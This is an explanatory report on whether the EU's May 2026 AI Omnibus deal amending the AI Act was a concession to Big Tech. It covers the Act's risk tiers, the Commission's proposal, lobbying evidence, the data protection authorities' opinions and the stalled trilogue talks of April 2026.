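# Was the EU's May 2026 AI Omnibus deal a concession to Big Tech?

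## What the AI Act required before it was amended

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties were to start in stages up to August 2027. On 7 May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed to amend it by delaying the rules for "high-risk" systems, removing machinery from its direct scope and banning AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. Critics said the deal showed Europe "caving in to Big Tech", according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies, had the opposite complaint, that lawmakers and governments should have gone further. Parliament said in *AI Act*, its press release on the final vote, that the amendments kept the law's "main provisions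 and risk-based approach". Whether the critics are right depends partly on what the Act required before the deal and which companies it covered.

### Four levels of risk

The Act applies to companies and public bodies that put AI on the EU market or use it there, wherever they are based. It divides most of its duties between providers, who develop and market AI systems, and deployers, who use them in their work. The European Commission, the EU's executive, illustrates this in its questions and answers on the Act with a CV-screening tool: the developer is the provider, and a bank that screens applicants with it is the deployer. The Act does not cover purely military systems or research done before a product reaches the market.

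Officials call the AI Act "risk-based" because its duties depend on what a system is for and grow with the harm it could do. It bans the riskiest uses outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists eight bans in the original text and a ninth added by the AI Omnibus, the amending law. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer its staff's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons such as checking whether a pilot is tired. A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

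High-risk systems, the next group, are legal but carry the Act's heaviest duties. A credit-scoring system is high-risk because it can lead to someone being refused a loan. Systems in the group below have only transparency duties. A chatbot has to let people know that they are talking to a machine, and the maker of an image generator has to mark its output as artificial in a machine-readable form. Everything else, such as a program that recommends music inside a connected toy, normally carries no duties under the Act. While preparing its proposal, the European Commission expected 85% of AI systems to fall into this last group, according to its FAQ.

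Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must set up risk management, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, build in logging and make it possible for a person to supervise the system while it runs. It must then put the system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Some providers can do this assessment themselves, while others must use an independent body. The provider must then add a CE marking, register the system in an EU database and keep the documentation for ten years.

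Deployers of high-risk systems have lighter duties. They must follow the instructions for use, assign a competent person to oversee the system and tell employees before using such a system at work. Public bodies, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. People can demand an explanation of a decision that has legal effects on them if it drew on a high-risk system's output.

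### Stand-alone systems and systems inside products

Under the original Act, a system could be high-risk because of its use or the product it belonged to. *Article 6*, which the European Commission has put online in its original form, sets out the test.

Stand-alone high-risk systems are those with a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Police software is high-risk only if it matches one of the specific uses on the list, such as assessing the risk that somebody will commit a crime.

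Under Article 6(3), a system whose use is on the high-risk list is exempt if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk. The system might perform only a narrow procedural task, for example, or improve work that a person has already finished. Systems that profile people never qualify. The provider needs no authority's approval beforehand, but it has to document its reasons and enter the system in the EU database. This registration lets outsiders see who has relied on the exemption, and it became one of the disputed points of the AI Omnibus.

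AI systems embedded in products are high-risk if they meet two conditions. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices, or be such a product itself. The product law must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Under European Commission guidance on AI in regulated products, a camera system that stops a robot when a person steps into its work area is a safety component. So is software that times the doors of a lift, even if the maker only wanted the lift to run efficiently, because a fault could injure a passenger.

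Annex I has two sections. For products in Section A, the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. For products in Section B, which include civil aviation, most of those requirements do not apply directly, and the EU instead writes corresponding requirements into the product law over time, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the AI Omnibus. Machinery was in Section A, so the maker of a machine with an AI safety component could face duties under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, as the law firm Cooley notes. The deal removed this overlap.

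### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform many different tasks. The large language model behind a chatbot is one example. A model becomes an AI system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The four risk levels apply to systems, while the model rules apply regardless of what anyone later uses the model for.

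As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, images or video. Its provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises such models. The provider must also give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", for example that it could help somebody carry out a chemical attack or a large cyberattack. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, and must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

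Only the provider owes these duties, so they don't apply to an employer that buys chatbot licences for its staff. Under the Commission's indicative test, a firm that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A firm that builds a model into a hiring tool instead takes on the duties of the provider of a high-risk system.

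### The original dates, and why standards mattered

The original clause on dates, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, set 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, with earlier or later dates for some provisions.

| Original date | What started, or was due to start |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans, and a duty to ensure that staff understand the AI they work with |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
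| 2 August 2026 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems; transparency duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for product-embedded high-risk systems |

The clause also delayed the Commission's power to fine model providers until August 2026, a year after their duties began. Models on the market before August 2025 had until August 2027 to comply. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules began would generally be covered only after a significant modification, so any delay also increases the number of exempt systems. By 7 May 2026 the bans and the model duties already applied, and the rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply in less than three months.

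Companies preparing for that date were waiting for harmonised standards, which turn the Act's general high-risk requirements into technical specifications. A provider that follows these standards gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume its system complies unless evidence shows otherwise. A provider may prove compliance in another way, but with less certainty about what an authority will accept. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for the AI standards in May 2023. They missed the August 2025 deadline, which became the official reason for the delay.

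Changing the dates required a new law. The Commission first proposes the law. The Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, then each adopt a negotiating position, or mandate. Representatives of all three agree on a text in closed talks called trilogues. The deal is provisional until both the Parliament and the Council have voted for it. The AI Act was proposed in April 2021 and received the Council's final approval in May 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The AI Omnibus took from 19 November 2025 to 29 June 2026.

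### Which companies the rules bind

In this dispute, "industry" covers companies with quite different interests. Big Tech means the largest US technology companies, mainly Alphabet (Google's owner), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. They run large online platforms or cloud services. They also develop general-purpose AI models, as do younger US companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Some European manufacturers are also very large, but their main concern is AI inside physical products. Reuters names Germany's Siemens and the Dutch company ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, among the businesses that called for machinery to be excluded.

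The original Act already treated small and medium-sized firms, which make up most of the EU's companies, more lightly than large ones. They could use simplified documentation and had free access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under an authority's supervision. The Act also caps fines for breaching the high-risk rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower for smaller firms and whichever is higher for large companies. The maximum fine is therefore €300,000 for a firm with a turnover of €10 million and €3 billion for one with a turnover of €100 billion.

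Business groups asked for different things before the negotiations. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, records that CCIA wanted fixed later dates for the high-risk rules and more time to mark AI-generated content. Several business organisations wanted product laws to govern AI in products the EU already regulates for safety. SME United, which represents smaller firms, wanted the high-risk rules delayed until standards and official guidance were available.

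The Act's definitions largely determine which industries each set of rules affects, even though the Act does not assign rules by industry. The model rules fall mainly on Big Tech and other large developers, because few companies can afford to train such models; manufacturers and small firms mostly buy them or build on them. The high-risk rules apply much more widely. For systems built into products, they mainly bind manufacturers. For stand-alone systems, they bind the companies that sell software for recruitment, exams or credit scoring, and the employers, banks and public authorities that use it. As Cooley points out, the deal postponed the high-risk duties but left the model duties on their original timetable. Much of the extra time therefore went to companies outside Big Tech.

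Big Tech still had something to gain. The high-risk list includes AI that targets job advertisements or filters applications, which matters to Microsoft as the owner of LinkedIn, as well as remote biometric identification and emotion recognition, whoever sells them. Companies that offer text and image generators must mark AI-generated content, and the deal gave them a few more months to do so for generators already on the market. The European Commission also expects providers of general-purpose systems to cooperate closely with firms that build high-risk systems on top of them, so a later deadline for those firms takes some pressure off the providers too.

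## November 2025 to January 2026: the Commission's proposal and the lobbying before it

The European Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025, less than nine months before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start. On the same day it proposed the Data Omnibus, a separate law that would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, along with other data rules. Critics and supporters often discussed the two together as the "Digital Omnibus", so their complaints and praise do not always concern the AI Act. The May 2026 deal settled only the AI Omnibus. Member states agreed on a position on the Data Omnibus only in October 2026, according to Rudl's *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

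### What the Commission wanted to change

The largest change in the Commission's proposal was to replace the fixed starting date of the high-risk rules with one that depended on whether companies had the help they needed to comply, such as harmonised standards or official guidelines. Once the Commission decided that this help was available, the rules would start six months later for stand-alone systems and twelve months later for product-embedded ones. A decision on 1 March 2027, for example, would have meant that the rules for recruitment software started on 1 September 2027. Without a decision, the rules would start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for product-embedded ones. The delay could therefore last up to 16 months for stand-alone systems and up to a year for product-embedded ones.

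The exemption for systems already on the market when the rules began would explicitly cover every unit of the same type and model. A company that had sold one unit before the deadline could keep selling identical ones afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements.

The Commission also wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems they had judged not high-risk under Article 6(3). Providers would still have to document their reasons and show them to an authority on request.

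Providers of image and text generators that were on the market before 2 August 2026 would get six more months, until 2 February 2027, to mark the output as artificial, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's commentary *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. Providers of newer generators would get no extra time.

The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, where "strictly necessary" to find and correct bias. The Commission also wanted to extend this permission to the providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, and to replace "strictly necessary" with "necessary". The developer of an ordinary chatbot could then use data on ethnicity to check whether its answers treated some groups worse than others. Companies could still use sensitive data only if other data, including artificial data, was not good enough, and they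 would still have to let nobody else access it and delete it once they had corrected the bias.

The AI Office would become the only supervisor of most AI systems whose provider had also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as a Google assistant built on Google's own model. The same would apply to AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission expected this work to need 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other posts. Google or Meta might well prefer one supervisor in Brussels to authorities in 27 countries, but the change would not have removed any of their duties.

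Two further changes were less specific to Big Tech. Companies would no longer have to make sure that their staff understand the AI they work with. Instead, the Commission and the member states would have to encourage training in AI. "Small mid-caps", firms that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a medium-sized company, would get some of the lighter treatment that smaller firms already had.

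The Commission's proposal did not include the machinery carve-out or the nudifier ban, both prominent parts of the final deal. For machinery, the Commission promised only guidelines on how the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation fit together.

### The official reasons

The Commission argued for the delay because the standards were late and many member states were late in naming the authorities and testing bodies that would apply the rules. Complying on the original date would therefore have cost companies more than the Commission had expected.

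The broader argument was about competitiveness. Niestadt recounts that the Commission had announced a programme to cut regulatory burdens in February 2025, and that the report on the EU economy by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had blamed excessive regulation for holding back European companies. National leaders asked for more simplification of digital rules on 23 October 2025. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives the overall target of cutting administrative burdens by at least 25% by the end of 2029, and by 35% for small and medium-sized firms. "Simplification is not deregulation," a Commission official told journalists at a briefing, according to Cyprus Mail. The newspaper itself also listed heading off criticism from Big Tech among the package's aims.

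The Commission expected the changes to save up to €429.5 million a year, according to Niestadt. More than half of this, €222.75 million, would come from dropping the training duty, and between €68 million and €204 million would come from the delay. The relief for small mid-caps would save €2.5 million.

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, the study of costs and alternatives that normally accompanies a major proposal. It argued that the amendments were "technical in nature" and left no policy options to compare. This is hard to accept for the registration and training duties, since keeping them was an obvious alternative. The argument is somewhat better for the delay, because the standards were late and the original date was close, but the Commission could still have compared different lengths of delay.

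The Commission's call for evidence on the whole digital package, open from 16 September to 14 October 2025, drew 513 responses, and 106 small and medium-sized firms answered a separate survey. Niestadt reports that business representatives wanted the high-risk rules to apply later, while campaign groups and citizens saw no need for a delay. Smaller firms mostly asked for guidance and support tools rather than changes to the law. Commission officials also held many private meetings with interested parties, as well as a "reality check" at which companies and others described their experience with the Act.

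*By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), a report for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, criticizes the Commission's planned new guidelines because they would set no transparency or balance requirements for reality checks. However, its evidence that large companies dominated the consultations comes from an earlier omnibus on corporate sustainability rules. For the AI Omnibus, anyone could at least answer the open call.

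### Pressure from companies and from Washington

Large European companies wanted a longer delay than the Commission proposed. On 10 November, nine days before the proposal, TechRepublic's *EU Considers Delaying Key AI Act Rules* (2025) reported that Airbus, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz had called for a two-year pause. None of the three is a Big Tech company. They build AI into their products or buy it for their operations.

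The US companies and their lobby groups made their requests in the call for evidence that autumn. CCIA wanted to delay the Act until at least 12 months after guidance, codes of practice or standards became available. Meta asked the Commission to pause the Act's implementation and enforcement to allow time for "meaningful reforms". Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of "legal uncertainties" for developers of AI models, TechRepublic reports. He was objecting to the rules for AI models, which had applied since August 2025 and which the proposal did not postpone.

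Shortly before the proposal came out, campaign groups and trade unions published a letter asking the Commission to halt any attempt to reopen the AI Act or the GDPR.

The US government had also lobbied Brussels to relax its digital rules, and President Trump had repeatedly threatened tariffs on countries whose rules "discriminate against American technology". The Commission confirmed to reporters that it was in "constant contacts" with Washington, but said that EU legislation was "not for a third country to decide". Chambers' *What is the European Commission's Digital Omnibus package*, a legal commentary, lists relations with the US among the main reasons the EU was reviewing its technology rules. That seems plausible, given the timing. But Trump's threats targeted the EU's digital rules in general, and none of these accounts traces a particular clause of the AI Omnibus to an American request.

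The Commission also stopped short of some ideas it had considered. According to TechRepublic, internal documents in early November included a one-year grace period for systems already on the market and would have postponed fines for breaching the transparency rules until August 2027. The published proposal gave existing generators six months to start marking their output and did not postpone the fines.

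### The comparison with lobby papers

The most detailed evidence of Big Tech's influence is *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back*, published on 14 January 2026 by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying. For each of eight proposed changes, the groups describe the likely effect, print the Commission's wording and quote what technology companies and their associations had written on the subject. The quotations on the AI Act all come from the call for evidence, so the Commission had them before it published its proposal.

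Only three of the eight changes concern the AI Act. The other five concern the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive (the EU law on cookies), so they belong to the Data Omnibus.

The study contains no overall count of matches. The figure of seven out of eight comes from a summary of the research by The Good Lobby (2026), another advocacy group. The exception is presumably a change that would make it easier for companies to take fully automated decisions about people, because Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl themselves conclude that insurers were mainly responsible for it.

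All three AI Act changes have a counterpart in the lobby papers, but the match is closer for some than for others.

| Change to the AI Act | What the lobby papers asked for | What the Commission proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Dot Europe: no registration of self-exempted systems. DigitalEurope: no registration at all, and no databases | No registration of self-exempted systems; registration stays for high-risk ones |
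| Start of the high-risk rules | CCIA and DigitalEurope: at least 12 months after standards are available. Meta: a pause for the Act as a whole | 6 or 12 months after standards or other help are available, with a latest date for each |
| Sensitive data | Google and ITI: permission to use it against bias in all AI systems and general-purpose models | The same, under conditions |

Dot Europe, DigitalEurope and ITI are associations whose members include Big Tech companies. The Commission gave Dot Europe exactly what it had asked for on registration, and gave Google and ITI exactly what they had asked for on the range of systems for which companies could use sensitive data. On the delay, the Commission adopted the idea of waiting for standards, but it gave stand-alone systems half the time the lobby groups wanted and rejected the general pause Meta had sought.

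The matches on data protection vary too. DigitalEurope wanted pseudonymised data not to count as personal when the recipient could not reasonably identify anyone from it, and the Commission's new definition of personal data would have much the same effect. Several associations asked the Commission to confirm that companies may train AI on personal data without first asking for consent, and it proposed to do so. Google wanted websites to be allowed to measure their own audience without a cookie banner, and the Commission proposed an exception for this. The match is looser on people's right to see the data a company holds about them. Google wanted an exemption when answering a request would take disproportionate effort, while the Commission wanted to let companies refuse people who abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. Both would weaken the right, but they are different tests,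 and the count of "seven out of eight" does not reflect this.

A match between two texts shows that the Commission and the lobbyists agreed, and the dates show that the Commission could have taken the idea from them, but neither shows that it did. The delay has an obvious alternative explanation, because the standards were late and companies far outside Big Tech also wanted more time. Niestadt notes that European telecoms operators asked for a further year once the standards were ready, and SME United also wanted to wait for the standards.

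Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl chose their examples by starting with changes they considered harmful and then looking for lobby papers that supported those changes. They did not count how many requests in the lobby papers the Commission had refused, so the share of matches is weak evidence of how often Big Tech got its way. They also left out the new powers of the AI Office and the training duty, the source of most of the expected savings.

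Some of the study's wording overstates the proposal. The groups describe the end of registration as a "blank check", although providers would still have had to show their reasoning to authorities on request. They discuss the change on sensitive data under a heading about training AI, but the AI Act clause allowed the use of such data only to detect and correct bias. They present the delay as a gift to Big Tech without naming any high-risk system that a Big Tech company sells. The study also examines only the Commission's first draft, which Parliament and the Council later changed.

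### Lobby spending and meetings with the far right

The study also reports that the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose by about a third, from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in the latest count. This total covers the whole industry and every EU law it lobbied on, so it doesn't show how much went into the AI Omnibus. It does show that technology companies had more capacity to write position papers and attend meetings. In June 2026 campaigners said that energy and chemicals companies were also spending more than ever, according to AFP's *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026).

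Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl report that Meta met far-right members of the European Parliament once in the previous parliamentary term and 38 times in the current one by January 2026, about a year and a half into the term. They count three party alliances as far right: the European Conservatives and Reformists, the Patriots, and Europe of Sovereign Nations. Four of the meetings took place in the week of 8 December 2025, and the records of most of those four mention the Digital Omnibus. The two organisations also report that a few days after the proposal came out, Google France's head of public affairs attended a dinner in Strasbourg with six hosts from the French far-right party Rassemblement National.

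The December meetings and the dinner came too late to influence the Commission's draft. They are better evidence of how the companies tried to win votes in Parliament, where the far right supported the proposal and the Social Democrats called it unacceptable deregulation. The study does not give figures for Meta's meetings with members of other parties, so it cannot show whether Meta had turned to the far right in particular or was lobbying everyone more.

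### How companies and lawyers responded

The Business and Human Rights Centre, which asks companies to answer allegations about their conduct, invited the companies named in the study to reply, but Google, Meta and Microsoft did not.

DigitalEurope (2026) rejected its description as a Big Tech lobby. Its members are 120 companies and 43 national associations. The companies all pay the same fee, and each member has one vote. It said its work on the AI Omnibus was mainly about sectors such as machinery, health technology and energy. This is a fair objection to treating DigitalEurope's papers as Big Tech's own, but it does not affect the quotations from Google, Meta or CCIA. DigitalEurope did not deny that the Commission had proposed much of what DigitalEurope wanted. Insurance Europe (2026), the insurers' association, replied that it had only sought clarity about automated decisions and that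 the Data Omnibus would leave people's safeguards in place.

Other business groups had defended the package from the first day. Markus Beyrer, director general of BusinessEurope, Europe's main employers' federation, said in its *Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025), "It is about democratic responsiveness, not about yielding to external pressure." BSA, the software industry's association, called the package a step "in the right direction" and asked lawmakers to continue.

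Law firms, which would have clients to advise whatever the outcome, tended to see the proposal as an adjustment rather than a surrender. Two days after the launch, Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) described the changes to the AI Act as "narrowly scoped". Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* argued that the proposal left the Act's risk-based structure alone and dealt with timing and procedure. This is right about the structure, since the Commission did not lift any of the bans or take any use off the high-risk list. It is less convincing about procedure, because the Commission wanted to permanently abolish the public register of companies that have exempted themselves, which is a check on how they use the exemption.

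### The data protection authorities' opinion

On 25 November 2025, the Commission consulted the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. They adopted their reply, *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), on 20 January 2026. They had no commercial interest in the outcome, but they did ask for a larger role for themselves, for instance as an observer on the board that coordinates the AI Act.

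They supported the aim of making the Act easier to apply. They also agreed in principle that companies should be able to use sensitive data to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk group, because such systems can discriminate too. But they wanted to keep the words "strictly necessary" and to limit the permission to cases where the bias could do serious harm. The change closely matches Google's request, but their qualified support makes it weaker evidence of a concession.

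The authorities were more worried about the delay. They conceded that some of the reasons for it were "at least partially objective", but noted that it would also widen the exemption for older systems. They doubted that a movable deadline would give companies legal certainty. CCIA also came to prefer fixed dates. The authorities asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency, and to keep any delay as short as possible.

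They also opposed ending the training duty. They saw a risk in the AI Office's new role, because national authorities might be unable to step in if the office had sole power over a system and chose not to act.

The EDPB and EDPS objected more strongly to the Data Omnibus in a second opinion, which SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026) covered in February. They urged lawmakers not to adopt the new definition of personal data, according to LexisNexis' *EDPB and EDPS publish joint opinion opposing Digital Omnibus personal data changes*. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl returned to the issue in October 2026, when *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026) described a Big Tech campaign against data protection with German and Irish support.

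The EDPB and EDPS objected most clearly to the AI Omnibus's plan to end registration. They argued that without registration, the public would not learn why a provider considered its system harmless, customers would find it harder to check a system before buying it, and authorities would not know which documents to request. They warned in their press release that providers would have an incentive to claim the exemption wrongly "to avoid public scrutiny" (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

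The Commission's working paper estimated that removing the registration duty would save at most 1,485 companies €100 a year each, or €148,500 in total. Such a small saving is a poor reason to give up a public check, so the technology lobby's request is a more plausible explanation for this change than for the delay. In March 2026 the Council and Parliament's committees both put a simplified registration duty back into the text.

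## March to May 2026: the negotiations and Germany's push for manufacturers

The member states agreed on the Council's mandate on 13 March 2026. Parliament's two lead committees adopted their position on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The full Parliament confirmed it on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The first trilogue took place the same day, according to Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026). The two mandates were close on most points but differed on AI inside regulated products, and that disagreement nearly prevented the negotiators from agreeing on the law at all.

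### Where the mandates agreed

SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026) lists the Council's changes to the Commission's proposal. Parliament's changes appear in its press release on the March vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and in Niestadt's (2026) note for MEPs, *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

| Issue | Council, 13 March | Parliament, 26 March |
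|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk rules | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for product-embedded ones | The same dates |
| Registration of self-exempted systems | Keep it, in a simpler form | Keep it, in a simpler form |
| Sensitive data for correcting bias | Only where strictly necessary | Only where strictly necessary |
| AI-made sexual images | Ban, also covering child sexual abuse material | Ban for images of identifiable people without consent, except for systems with effective safeguards |
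| AI in regulated products | The AI Act still applies; the Commission writes guidance | Product laws take over from the AI Act's direct rules |

Parliament and the Council both replaced the Commission's movable starting dates with fixed ones. They chose the latest dates the Commission had proposed, so companies would get the longest delay even if the standards were ready early.

EU governments and lawmakers both went against the technology lobby on registration. On 10 April, 15 trade associations, including CCIA, Dot Europe, ITI and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, asked negotiators to return to the Commission's plan and drop the duty to register (BSA, *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Ten days later, MLex's *EU governments, lawmakers have agreed on less controversial AI law changes* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed to keep it. By then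 they had also agreed on sensitive data and staff training.

The associations also wanted a 12-month grace period for marking AI-generated content, covering new generators as well as those already on the market. The Commission had proposed six months, for existing generators only, and Parliament had proposed three. The final deal gave existing generators four months, until 2 December 2026. The associations therefore got less than the Commission had first offered on the two requests that mattered most to companies selling chatbots and image generators.

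### How the nudifier ban got into the law

Over the winter, people used Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, to make millions of sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. In the Council, Spain then proposed adding a ban.

The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) shows how other governments reacted in February. Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia supported the aim, though Ireland asked for careful drafting and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing EU laws. Finland opposed adding new bans because they could delay the whole package and leave companies unsure what would apply in August. Belgium later called the ban a precondition of its support for the law, in a statement annexed to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation* (2026). The 15 trade associations supported it too.

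The ban also played a part in Parliament's internal bargaining. Laura Caroli, who worked on the original AI Act as an adviser to the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei, gives the fullest account. In *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (2026), she writes that the left, which was in a minority, chose to use its political influence on the ban and in return let the right pursue its priorities for industry. According to Caroli, the left was betting that the Commission and the member states would reject the exemption for regulated products, forcing the right to give it up later.

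The March vote fits her account. The centre and right-wing groups together hold fewer than 569 seats, so many members further left must have voted for a mandate that included the exemption. After the committee vote, Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal and one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, also presented the ban as part of a compromise among the centrist parties. But the Council had put a ban in its own mandate five days before the committees voted, so the left may have accepted the exemption in return for a ban it would have got anyway.

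### Parliament's plan for regulated products

Parliament wanted to move all twelve product laws in Section A of Annex I, including those on machinery, medical devices and radio equipment, to Section B. The Commission would then have written AI requirements into each law at what Caroli calls "some unspecified future date".

This idea had strong support in Parliament well before the final talks. In February, Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules* reported that the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), Parliament's largest group, wanted a lighter regime for all industrial sectors. The liberal group Renew wanted broad exemptions for industrial AI and for AI sold between businesses, and the European Conservatives and Reformists wanted lighter rules for systems that did not affect safety. Together the three groups were close to a majority.

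Parliament's lead negotiators were divided. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member, said after the committee vote that the EU should not "punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products". Her co-negotiator, McNamara, warned that moving AI rules into sector laws could be "deregulatory rather than simplifying", according to The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026).

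### The manufacturers and the German chancellor

On 12 March, the day before the Council settled its mandate, more than 40 industry associations used DigitalEurope's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) to ask both institutions for the same move from Section A to Section B. They included the German industry federation BDI, the German electrical industry association ZVEI, the carmakers' association ACEA and MedTech Europe. Most signatories represented manufacturers or national technology sectors.

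They argued that makers of machines, medical devices and radio equipment would have to prove compliance twice, with overlapping and possibly conflicting paperwork. They cited a Commission estimate that a small or medium-sized firm developing a high-risk system could face initial costs of up to €319,000, and an industry-backed estimate of €600,000 that included certification and staff. Both figures cover compliance with the whole AI Act, so they overstate the cost of the overlap.

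The associations also asked the EU to pass the delay as a separate law, as it had done with sustainability reporting in 2025. This would have separated the August deadline from the dispute over products. The institutions kept everything in one law, so neither side could get the delay without settling the exemption.

Individual manufacturers lobbied too. Bracy's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports that a Siemens spokesperson told Politico the reform had to deliver on "stopping double regulation". On 21 April, the medical technology company Siemens Healthineers asked the German digital ministry to help move the medical device laws to Section B. Its letter, *Bitte um Unterstützung im Trilog zum AI Act* (2026), pointed out that independent bodies already had to check many medical devices containing software, and that certification could take 12 to 24 months.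 Nobody had yet formally designated such bodies for the AI Act. The company also rejected a clause giving product law precedence where it overlapped with the AI Act, because it expected years of argument, and eventually court cases, over the boundary between the two.

Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, publicly backed the manufacturers. After a meeting of EU leaders in March, he said that industry, including start-ups, had supplied "a fairly extensive list of proposals" on the AI rules and that many would be taken into account, as osna.fm's *German Chancellor Merz Calls for Full Overhaul of EU AI Rules* reports. On 19 April, he called for easier rules for industrial AI at the opening of the Hannover Messe, a large industrial trade fair. That month he also promised German chief executives he would try to free industrial AI from a "regulatory straightjacket", according to IAPP's *EU agrees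 to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*.

On 20 April, Merz spoke to "Made for Germany", an initiative of more than 100 companies that had promised over €800 billion of investment in the country. He thanked Siemens' chief executive, Roland Busch, as the representative of the initiative's founders. He said that his government was open to changing data protection law or other rules if companies needed this to use their data. The official text, Merz (2026), *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz*, does not mention the AI Act by name.

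The Social Democrats, the junior partner in his coalition, wrote to German members of the European Parliament urging them to oppose the changes he wanted, according to CADE's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules*.

### The failed session of 28 April

In mid-April the Council made an offer on industrial AI, which Parliament's negotiators considered too small, Table.Media reported. On 23 April, Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the member states had refused to weaken the rules at all. Germany was therefore still losing the argument in the Council four days after Merz's speech in Hannover.

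Spain, Denmark and Slovenia argued against the transfer in a joint paper, *Simplification Without Deregulation*. Their main point was that machinery law shared the AI Act's general aim of safety but lacked some of its specific requirements, such as those on training data. To cut duplication, they instead proposed a single assessment under both laws, joint guidelines, and "bridge standards" to show what the AI Act adds to each product law.

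The session that began in Brussels at 1 p.m. on 28 April was meant to be decisive, but it broke down at around 2 a.m. the next day. "It was not possible to reach an agreement with the European Parliament," an official from Cyprus, which was chairing the Council, told Reuters. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that some countries and lawmakers had insisted on exempting industries that already had their own safety rules.

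Each side blamed the other. Kokalari said the Council had to show it was "serious about cutting bureaucracy", but Benifei said a full transfer would split the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics" and suggested looking for alternatives with the Council. DigitalEurope's director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, welcomed the extra time and said a better deal could avoid up to €31 billion in unnecessary costs.

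The Greens accused the EPP of deliberately stalling with the support of the far right. Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* said the orders to stall came from Merz and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, who belong to the same German party. It also said Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, had proposed a two-week pause instead of acting as an honest broker. The Greens' negotiator, Kim van Sparrentak, called it a "German EPP coup".

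Caroli also reports that the EPP was "allegedly" taking cues from Berlin and that the Commission, at first firmly against the exemption, had begun to soften. The two accounts agree on Germany's role, but neither contains evidence that Berlin gave the EPP orders. The EPP also had its own reasons to hold out, because it had wanted the exemption since February and had a mandate for it.

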